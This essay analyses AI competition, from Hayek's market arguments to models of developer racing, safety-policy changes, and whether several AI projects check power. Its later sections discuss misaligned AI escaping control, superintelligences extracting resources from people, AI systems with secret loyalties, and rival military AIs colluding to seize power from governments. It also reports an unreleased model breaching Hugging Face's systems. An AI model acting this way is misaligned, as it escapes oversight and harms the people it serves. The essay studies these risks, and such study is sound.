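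Hayek admitted that nobody can test his theory directly, because an observer who does not already know the facts cannot tell how many of them competition has missed. People can only check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others, and he thought history clearly showed that they do. But that history compares markets with human planners, so it is weak evidence about planners with highly capable AI. Hayek also insisted that critics compare markets with methods that are actually available, and he accepted that an economy could produce more if someone could enter all its knowledge into one computer. If AI brings such a computer closer, then by his own standard markets need to be compared with planning again.

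The Cosmos Institute puts the burden of proof on those who would replace markets. An entrepreneur who bets wrong loses her own capital, but a society that dismantles its price system cannot undo the decision. That is a good reason to experiment on a small scale first, but it isn't evidence about what AI will be able to do. The institute also says nothing suggests that AI that could replace markets is close, but this is a forecast, and AI has often advanced faster than forecast.

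### Noticing an opportunity

Kirzner illustrates the distinction in the title of his note *Information-Knowledge and Action-Knowledge* with a story about a mother who cannot soothe her teething child. A travelling salesman offers her a colourful toy for five dollars, and the child is delighted. She then sees that the toy is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had known about the marbles but had never thought of using them.

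Kirzner (1997), in *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process*, contrasts alertness with deliberate search. A person who searches knows roughly what she is looking for, whereas an alert entrepreneur notices a chance of profit that nobody had suspected. If alertness is more than having data, a planner with complete records of every factory and consumer might still miss the best opportunities. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, concludes that removing the market would remove entrepreneurs, and that AI could not recreate them.

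But noticing differs from searching largely because attention is scarce. The mother did not go through her kitchen asking whether each object might calm a child, because people do not have time to do that. Cheap and numerous AI agents could examine far more combinations than any person, and would find by search much of what people now find by luck.

Boettke and colleagues offer a deeper version of the argument, taken from Polanyi. Scientists recognise promising problems through a skill they cannot put into words, and without it they would not know what to look for. But machines have learned some other tacit skills, such as driving. An AI able to do all the mental work people do could, by definition, also notice opportunities.

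Kirzner's argument is stronger as a claim about motives. According to *Discovery and the Deepself*, an article on his work, he thinks people tend to notice what it is in their interest to notice. A salaried manager gains little by noticing that her department is unnecessary, while an outsider who could take over its customers gains a lot. However alert an AI is, someone has to want it to look for such things and to act on what it finds.

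### Whether one organisation could run the trials

A single organisation could run many trials itself. It could open cafés with different menus, sell several kinds of music player, or pay separate teams to work on the same research problem. As long as customers could refuse to buy, it would learn a good deal about what they wanted, even if it owned every shop.

A single organisation running the economy would also decide which trials took place. Hayek observed that only the managers' knowledge can affect an organisation's decisions. The Walkman is evidence for both sides. Sony, a single company, tried the product despite unfavourable research of its own. But if Morita had given way to his colleagues, another electronics company could still have made a portable player, whereas in an economy run by one organisation, a single refusal could end the idea.

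Stopping a failing project is harder than starting a new trial. Boettke and colleagues explain that in a market, a firm that keeps losing money eventually cannot pay for labour and materials, so it has to leave the business. This happens whether or not anyone admits a mistake. A single organisation could keep funding a failing project with money from its successful ones, and the people with the power to close it might be the people who approved it.

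AI could help with this. The organisation could have an AI judge every project by the same standard and could commit in advance to closing those that missed their targets. Another comment under the Cosmos essay points out that large firms often have the tools and people to do what a start-up does, and that those people often leave to found the start-up. An AI that judged internal ideas well might let a firm replace some trial and error with planning.

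A rule for closing projects does not help when the whole organisation is wasteful. Suppose all its cafés spend 4 on a meal that a different method could produce for 3. Comparing the cafés would not reveal the waste, and the accounts would look healthy because customers had nowhere else to go. In a competitive market, anyone who thought she could make the meal for 3 could try it at her own expense, without the existing cafés' permission. To get the same check, the organisation would have to let outsiders use labour and materials for projects it had rejected and keep any customers they won from it, which would mean having competitors again.

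### More centralisation without a full plan

The need for outside prices and for people free to try what others have rejected is a strong argument against having only one firm, but it doesn't establish how many independent firms an economy needs. One commenter on the Cosmos essay compares an ant colony with a human body. Neither has a central planner, since individual ants and cells do most of the work locally, but the body is far more centralised. AI could make an economy much more like a body without anyone planning the whole of it, which the commenter takes to be what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mean.

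Coase's account of firms allows the same outcome. If AI makes large organisations cheaper to manage, firms will do more for themselves and buy less from others. AI may also make it cheaper to compare suppliers and write contracts, which would help small firms. The Austrian economists do not predict which effect will be larger. They would leave that question to competition between firms of different sizes, which works only while new firms can enter.

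The economist Daron Acemoglu accepts Hayek's case for decentralisation but doubts that markets will still provide it. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, he calls "AI socialism" a superficial critique of Hayek, partly because a central authority can use good information for bad ends. Acemoglu writes that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible, during a famine that killed five million people.

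Acemoglu is more worried that private companies will centralise information. He saw Google and Microsoft leading in generative AI, and argued that control of data makes it hard for new firms to enter the market. A large share of humanity might then get its information from the same model. Several developers now compete to build the best models, so his account of two dominant companies is out of date, but the danger of a shared model remains. If a thousand independent cafés all ask one model what to sell, they may all choose the same products, and people will learn little more from their results than from those of a single chain.

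Thinking Machines warns of a similar uniformity, because each developer uses its last model to help train the next, and everyone who uses the new model gets the same character. Competition among AI developers may therefore affect how much people discover across the wider economy, as well as whether small firms can get good AI. Hayek's followers have long used his argument to oppose regulation, but Acemoglu thinks keeping information decentralised in the age of AI may require it.

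## The case that rivalry among AI developers raises the risk of catastrophe

Competition among AI developers may lower prices and benefit the rest of the economy, but their race to build more capable AI could still be dangerous because one developer's speed creates risks for everyone.

Suppose three developers each expect to be worth 100 billion dollars if AI goes well, and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. One of them can finish a month sooner by skipping some tests, which adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. The added risk costs it 1 billion in expected value. If the head start is worth 2 billion, it skips the tests, although each rival also loses 1 billion. The rivals face the same choice. If all three skip the tests, nobody gets ahead and each loses 3 billion in expected value. People who own no part of any developer face the same three points of added risk and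 have no say in it.

Competition among firms that only use AI, such as cafés competing for customers, does not directly raise the risk of catastrophe.

### An early model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams share a level of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

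In a model of an AI race where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), and the probability of disaster is 1 − s for the winner's s. Capability ranges from 0 to μ, and enmity, e, measures how much worse a team considers a rival's safe win than its own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which with n teams is 1/n of the time. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), and teams take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. With μ and e both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity lowers these to 0 and 60%.

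Knowing about rivals' progress can make disaster more likely. If the two teams can see each other's capability, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut its precautions.

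Teams in this model choose their precautions once, so waiting doesn't help them learn how to make AI safer. Gan's model resembles economists' models of patent races but adds safety research that takes time.

### Capability, safety knowledge and danger

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe is a disastrous failure or a loss of control, most likely caused by AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

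Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%. The developer chooses one share, x, for capability research and keeps it throughout, and customers get the rest. Capability, F, grows at the rate

φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is the developer's total computing power, which doubles every six months. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research. It rises tenfold over the period, because better AI helps with research. The square root means that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace. A developer that puts half its computing power into research finishes in 18 months, and one that puts in a quarter finishes in about 22.

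Safety knowledge, S, builds up with time and keeps reducing danger as models improve. The rate at which catastrophe threatens in any month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of using a model of the current capability, and k is the danger of moving to a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Both grow with capability. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

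The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly rates, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down lowers H because developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but it also raises H because they spend longer exposed to danger at that level. The first effect is larger in Gan's main case. At racing speed, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.083, from about 1.39 to 1.31, which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Gan calls this reduction in H the value of a month and writes it as 8.3%.

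### Why each developer goes faster than all of them would choose

If no catastrophe happens, every developer ends the period with a business of the same basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. A developer that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together. Developers also prefer earlier profits, and discount later ones at a rate r of 0.25% a month.

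Suppose first that a common rule limits every developer equally and sets their research share. The industry then loses only r from a month's delay, because the delay does not change who wins the prize. Developers as a group would accept the delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%.

A developer deciding alone gets less safety from a delay and pays more for it. If there are N developers, each creates 1/N of the hazard, so one that slows by itself removes only 1/N of the danger they could remove together. It loses r from later profits, and it also loses κ(N − 1)π/N from worse odds of winning the prize. In that expression κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Multiplying both costs by N gives the smallest value of a month for which the developer would accept the delay:

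Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls this the racing hurdle. The faster developers go, the more a month's delay would help. They keep speeding up until that benefit reaches the hurdle, so a higher hurdle means faster development. With three developers, κ is 7.5% a month and π is one half, so the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
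|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 0.75 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 1.0 + 9.6 = 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

Four developers put everything except the fixed safety share into research and leave no computing power for customers.

The comparison between two, three and four developers assumes that, for a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, developers may slow down as their number grows. Even then, total risk rose with each added developer in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

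### What would slow the race

Developers would race this fast only if they both competed for the prize and ignored the danger to others. If the prize went to a developer at random, three developers would put only 0.33% of their computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each took into account all the danger from its own research, they would put in 3.1%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 33%.

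One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Devoting more computing power to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe, but racing undoes part of the gain. In Gan's model, when every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, AI becomes less dangerous at any given speed, so developers speed up and put all their remaining computing power into research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with about 4% for the same safety share under a common rule. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets safety controls but no limit on speed.

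The race also disappears if every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. Nobody can then get ahead by moving faster. Each developer's research also advances the whole industry, so when it chooses its own pace, it faces the industry's choice on a smaller scale. Developers therefore slow to the same pace as they would under a common rule.

That result is a useful check on the argument because it shows that the danger comes from the contest for a lead, not from the number of organisations. It is a much weaker guide to policy, because developers could keep some research private or publish it late, which would bring back part of the contest. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, could also use the published findings.

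### The assumptions behind the numbers

Gan assumed both the 75% probability and the racing speed. The probability and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that three developers would put exactly half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how far a common rule would slow real developers if they were racing this fast and AI were this dangerous, but it cannot show that either is true.

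A third input, how much a pause reduces the risk, matters just as much. Gan assumes that pausing for a year at the start of the takeoff period, while safety research continues, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If researchers learned nothing by waiting, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, so developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Someone who thinks researchers learn about safety mainly by studying more capable models would expect a smaller benefit from a pause than Gan does.

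Gan also reports a case with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the figure a forecasting group gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In this case, a common rule reduces the probability to 3.8%, so racing adds 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 in the main case. The racing hurdle is also lower, at 1.7% a month, but is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the common rule would lengthen the takeoff period to about 48 months.

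Surveys of AI researchers give lower median probabilities, of 5 to 10%. Gan argues that a forecast that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher. But if the probability is below about 12%, Gan's explanation of the speed fails, because developers would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest for the prize, just to earn their profits sooner.

The common rule in these comparisons is the one that is best for the developers as a group. It leaves out consumers' gains from getting better AI sooner, which would favour a faster pace, and all the losses to people outside the industry in a catastrophe, which would favour a slower one. The figure of 69 months is therefore not an estimate of the best pace for society. Under the rule, almost 95% of computing power would serve customers, who would have plenty of the existing AI but would wait more than four years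 longer for the most capable kind. If a common rule could delay AI by no more than a year, the best such rule would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe in the main case.

Developers in the model also cannot change speed partway through, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can do so at any time.

### Why firms might race towards something they expect to be bad

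*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make the race more dangerous, but through a different mechanism. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In Gan's model, each added developer brings its own computing power, so the two results depend on different assumptions about where resources come from.

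They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that number, a firm that builds AGI can expect to benefit. Suppose, for example, that the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, that every firm loses 200 if there is one, and that the probability of catastrophe is 40% whoever builds AGI first. Building it first has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it first, a firm gains nothing and still faces the 40% risk of catastrophe, for an expected value of −80, so each firm tries to be first.

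According to an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. A rule that binds every company would free each of them from having to keep up with the others. This explanation is plausible, but an established company might also want rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to follow.

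Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few enough firms, it can also make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also help by making private firms more cautious.

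The two models differ on what happens when one firm slows down. The Harris article reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is large compared with the basic value of their businesses, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the border between the two, so a small slowdown by one developer would leave the others' speed unchanged.

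### An experiment with paired players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 units more whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

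Choosing Unsafe put a player's own earnings at risk. A player who won or tied could lose everything earned in the game, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Even with the 90% maximum, a player could raise her expected earnings by taking a little risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, she would win the whole prize with a 10% chance of losing everything, so her expected earnings would be about 99 units.

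Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. They chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10%, a condition the researchers added after seeing early results.

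The findings about rivalry are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern is that people copied their opponents. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. A regression of the type planned in advance gives a smaller effect that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

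The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was significant when the regression included each player's first choice (p = 0.048), but not when it was left out (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way.

The experiment also tests only part of the argument about AI developers. Every participant had a rival, so there was no group without competition for comparison. Unsafe players endangered only their own winnings, whereas the models depend on danger to others. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits. Their results do suggest that one developer's shortcuts could encourage another's, an idea worth testing in a larger experiment with a shared hazard.

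### What developers have changed because of rivals

The best-documented case of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of competition is Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original safety policy promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

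This is close to Gan's argument about one developer's restraint, but it is evidence of how a company reasons, not of rivals having exploited a pause. The policy states that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and no company could achieve some of the strictest protections without government help.

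In April 2025, OpenAI made its safety commitments depend on what its rivals do. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which lets one developer's carelessness justify lower standards at another. The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

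There is less evidence that competition has already reduced developers' safety work. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Pressure from rivals is an obvious explanation, but OpenAI had also automated some of its testing, which would save time in any case.

Competition can also improve safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring AI developers, points out that safety is often part of a product's quality. Customers leave a company whose AI makes costly mistakes, so the paper expects fierce competition to encourage considerable investment in preventing ordinary accidents. It finds that catastrophic risks are more neglected, and cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. This fits the economic argument, since changing supplier protects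 a customer from an unreliable product but not from a catastrophe.

Developers have also sometimes copied each other's precautions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These measures let the companies keep releasing models, and Anthropic described the cost of its own as reasonable. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, a step that would have put it behind its rivals.

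Under its new policy, Anthropic will still delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are weaker. If several developers are close together and some are careless, which is the situation that worries Gan, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one.

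## The case for several AI developers as a check on power

If a country ended the race among its AI developers by allowing only one, that developer might charge fair prices, keep improving its models and take great care over safety, but nothing would force it to. Customers would have no other supplier, and the government might depend on it too heavily to object to its conduct. The main argument for having several developers is that they would supply this missing pressure, rather than that they would be more efficient.

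Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make this case in Forethought's comparison of one Western AGI project with several. They mostly use "Western" to mean American. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one, both of which would require heavy involvement by the US government.

### One Western project or several

Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing less than it might seem, even though the project would have no Western competitor. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulators could slow down several projects without merging them. Rivals also have some reasons to be careful, because they gain by exposing faults in each other's systems and by publishing safety research that makes them look responsible.

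Merging American AI developers into one project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead, and a long lead would give the United States room to slow down later, when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan, and bureaucracy might slow the merged American project. A government that had merged its developers to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, however far ahead it was.

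Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would control more resources than any one of several competing projects would, and it would probably work more closely with the government, since a president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. The rest of the world would probably have worse access to advanced AI, since no competitor would push the project to sell its best models.

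Concentrating AI development in one project could make a coup easier. Someone might build secret loyalties into an AI system, so that it covertly serves its developer or a small group. With several projects, more outsiders have the skill to detect this and a motive to expose it. But competition could also make a coup easier, because a chief executive in a close race has an excuse to skip the checks that would catch such a plot.

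The government could limit a single project's power by law, for example by banning it from political lobbying or requiring it to let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought objects that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". The officials who imposed them could also remove them.

The main security worry is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks. Forethought thinks centralising would be more likely to stop less skilled thieves than to stop China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to try. Forethought also expects the government to be able to secure several projects, but admits having no special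 expertise in security.

The paper tentatively concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. It also suggests that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen.

### How the verdict depends on the risk of losing control

Forethought puts the probability of doom from misaligned AI below 10% and accepts that its verdict could be wrong if the danger is greater. People can use AI to seize power only if it obeys them, so the more likely humans are to lose control of AI altogether, the less it matters who would otherwise have controlled it.

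Suppose a single project would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth, but would bring a 3% chance of permanent dictatorship if people kept control. Suppose also that several projects would bring no risk of dictatorship, and that losing control and permanent dictatorship are equally bad.

| Risk of losing control with several projects | Total risk with several | Total risk with one |
|---|---|---|
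| 5% | 5% | 4% + 2.9% = 6.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% + 1.8% = 41.8% |

Someone who starts from 5% should prefer several projects, and someone who starts from 50% should prefer one, even if they agree about everything else.

The reduction of a fifth is also open to dispute. Forethought doubts that centralising would lower the risk much, because it expects the race with China to intensify. Gan's model implies a much larger reduction, because it includes no foreign rivals and so a lone developer has no one to race.

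Each extra project is also another chance to build a system that escapes control. If four projects each had an independent 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 19%. That figure would be lower if developers used similar methods, because their projects would tend to succeed or fail together. One escaped system would be catastrophic only if other AI systems could not contain it. The argument for a single project is therefore stronger if attacking with AI is easier than defending with it.

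### How a superintelligence might treat people it does not care about

Several rival AI systems might protect people even if every one of the systems escaped human control. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a system that gives no weight to human welfare and whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy or steal it.

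The AI system trades rather than steals if a government can punish theft and people lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then supposes that the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The system must choose between taking everything now and taking a moderate amount in every period so that people have a reason to stay.

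Let S be what the system gets by taking everything, T what it gets each period by taking a moderate amount, and s what it gets in each later period if people have left. Its patience, δ (delta), is the value it puts on zinc in the next period as a fraction of the value of zinc now. Moderation pays if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the system holds back as long as it values the next period's zinc at least half as much as today's.

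The same condition applies to a lone AI system that people cannot escape. Here s is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with lasting control of a territory does better by taxing it than by plundering it. A lone AI system might bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more.

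In the last case, the system has only one chance to deal with people, perhaps because many systems have weak claims to the same zinc. The system would take any stock people built up, so they make only enough for themselves. It can then either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. If a trade is worth 5 to the system and ignoring people is worth 4, it pays in advance as long as waiting for the zinc reduces the value of the trade by no more than a fifth. Thompson adapts this case from research on trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

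| People's position | What a patient system does | What an impatient system does |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Trades | Trades |
| They cannot punish theft but can leave | Takes a moderate amount each period | Takes everything, after which some people move to a rival that takes less |
| They can neither punish theft nor leave | Takes a moderate amount each period | Takes everything, then whatever people still make |
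| The system has no lasting stake in them | Pays in advance | Ignores them, and they live at subsistence level |

The rows follow Thompson's ranking of human welfare, from best to worst. The worst outcome requires that people cannot punish the system, that they cannot leave, and that the system gives little weight to the future.

The payoffs in the model support only part of this ranking. A system that pays in advance gives people the same top payoff as an effective government, yet Thompson ranks it last. In the model, people also lose the same amount to a patient system whether or not they can leave, so having rivals to flee to helps them only if the system is impatient.

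Rivals would matter more in a model where each system chose what share of people's output to take. Suppose people make 10 tonnes of zinc if they can keep all of it, and one tonne less for every ten percentage points a system takes. A lone system gets the most by taking half, which leaves people with 2.5 of the 5 tonnes they make. If people could move freely, they would leave a system that took 50% for one that took 40%, and competition would lower the rate, just as it lowers prices. If moving were difficult, each system could take more before people left.

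Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers propose building AI that cares only about the near future, so that it is less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns against this because an AI without this patience would have no reason to restrain itself if it became powerful anyway.

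An AI system that could last a long time won't necessarily be patient. If it expects a rival to take its territory next year, it has a reason to take everything it can from the people there this year. Competition between systems could therefore give people alternatives while also weakening each system's reason to treat them well.

### Whether people would have anything to offer or anywhere to go

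All of Thompson's cases except the first depend on people producing something useful to the system that it could not get more easily without them. He argues that they would, because of comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence were better than people at making zinc, its time might be more valuable spent designing tiny machines or solving problems of space travel, so it would gain by leaving zinc production to people.

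This argument works when the system's time is the scarce resource. But because AI can be copied, the scarce resources may instead be land and energy, which people also use. Suppose the land and energy that support one zinc producer could instead run a machine that makes ten times as much. The system would gain more by replacing her than by taxing her, even if it took everything she made. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that it may become more efficient to replace people even at tasks where they have a comparative advantage.

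Carvalho adds that people may become less productive as AI improves. A student who reads that AI now beats 85% of entrants in programming contests has less reason to learn to program. If many students decide not to learn, AI will surpass a larger share of the next generation even if it doesn't improve.

Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient system might want nothing from people. It would then have no reason to rob them, but it might harm them in other ways, such as by polluting, and he suggests that they could pay it to stop. However, people who produce nothing the system wants have nothing to pay it with.

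Threatening to withhold work also fails if the system can force people to work. Thompson discusses slavery under a lone system with a lasting stake, and expects that the system would provide enslaved people with food, healthcare and education where these increased output. His argument that catastrophe is avoidable therefore allows for outcomes most people would consider catastrophic.

Thompson notes that moving may not protect people, because they may be unable to flee, the systems may collude, or one may be far stronger than the rest. Customers can easily switch AI suppliers today. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. But these customers still have courts and police to protect them, while someone fleeing a superintelligence that no government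 can restrain would have to get herself and her livelihood out of its reach.

### Competition policy as a protection for democracy

Carvalho is more worried about the people who own AI than about AI escaping control. He proposes that competition policy should aim to limit control over the economy as well as protect consumers and innovation. The 2020 merger of the American mobile carriers T-Mobile and Sprint mainly risked higher prices and worse service, and a merger of that kind could hardly threaten democracy. Control of the AI that every industry relied on might threaten it.

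A firm that has cut its staff and reorganised its work around AI cannot easily go back. If the leading AI developers acted together, they could raise prices and take much of the firm's profit. They could also refuse to serve a firm or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national labour strike. If developers competed and new ones could enter, customers could switch systems at low cost, including when they suspected theirs was biased against them. In a 2024 paper, the economist Anton Korinek and a co-author also warn that concentration in the AI industry could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power.

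Carvalho presents his proposal as a return to the original purpose of American competition law. Senator John Sherman, the main author of the Sherman Act of 1890, argued that a country that rejects kings in politics "should not endure a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of necessities.

Market shares are a poor measure of this kind of control. In Carvalho's example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth 100 billion dollars and has it buy 51% of ten companies worth 10 billion each. Each of those then buys 51% of ten companies worth 1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth 300 billion, for an investment that Carvalho puts at 90 billion. If the companies are all in different industries, no industry becomes more concentrated. Carvalho therefore wants regulators to map who controls whom across the whole economy.

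He also argues that without such measures AI might not bring the rapid growth that many economists expect. Wealthy families could use robots to make what they want on their own estates and stop trading with everyone else. Gross domestic product (GDP) mostly counts what people buy and sell, so it could then shrink even if the economy was producing just as much. The harm would be that everyone else had lost their income and influence.

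Competition among AI developers would not prevent this. Carvalho says that owners could stop needing workers no matter how many firms sell AI, and a thousand such owners may have as little reason to pay for schools as one. He therefore also proposes choosing some legislators by lot. But he thinks citizens may still have to rely on rivalry within the elite to protect their freedom, and a single owner would have no rivals for them to side with.

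Carvalho's case for several developers is stronger for countries. He wants democracies other than the United States to build their own AI, partly so that one attack or energy crisis cannot disable all of them and partly so that they can try different approaches. He argues that even a superintelligence could not accurately simulate every way of developing AI and adapting to it. He describes the whole scenario as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and expects less concentration if advanced AI turns out to be cheap to build.

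### Rivals that collude or fight

Several powerful systems can check each other only if they remain independent, and even then they may do harm by fighting. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one superintelligent system and many "a real dilemma". Competition among many systems would be very hard to predict and could be disastrous for some people, while a single system would have absolute power over humanity, which someone would be tempted to abuse. The book suggests that rival systems might negotiate a shared goal to avoid conflict and protect the people they serve.

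The same ability to negotiate would be dangerous if the systems did not serve people. Cotra considers a future in which AI runs both the American and the Chinese armed forces. Developers would probably have trained the two sets of systems in similar ways, so both might be badly misaligned. They might then cooperate to take power from both governments, even if their goals differed. Separate ownership does little to prevent this, and stronger rivalry could increase the risk by giving each government a reason to hand more control to AI.

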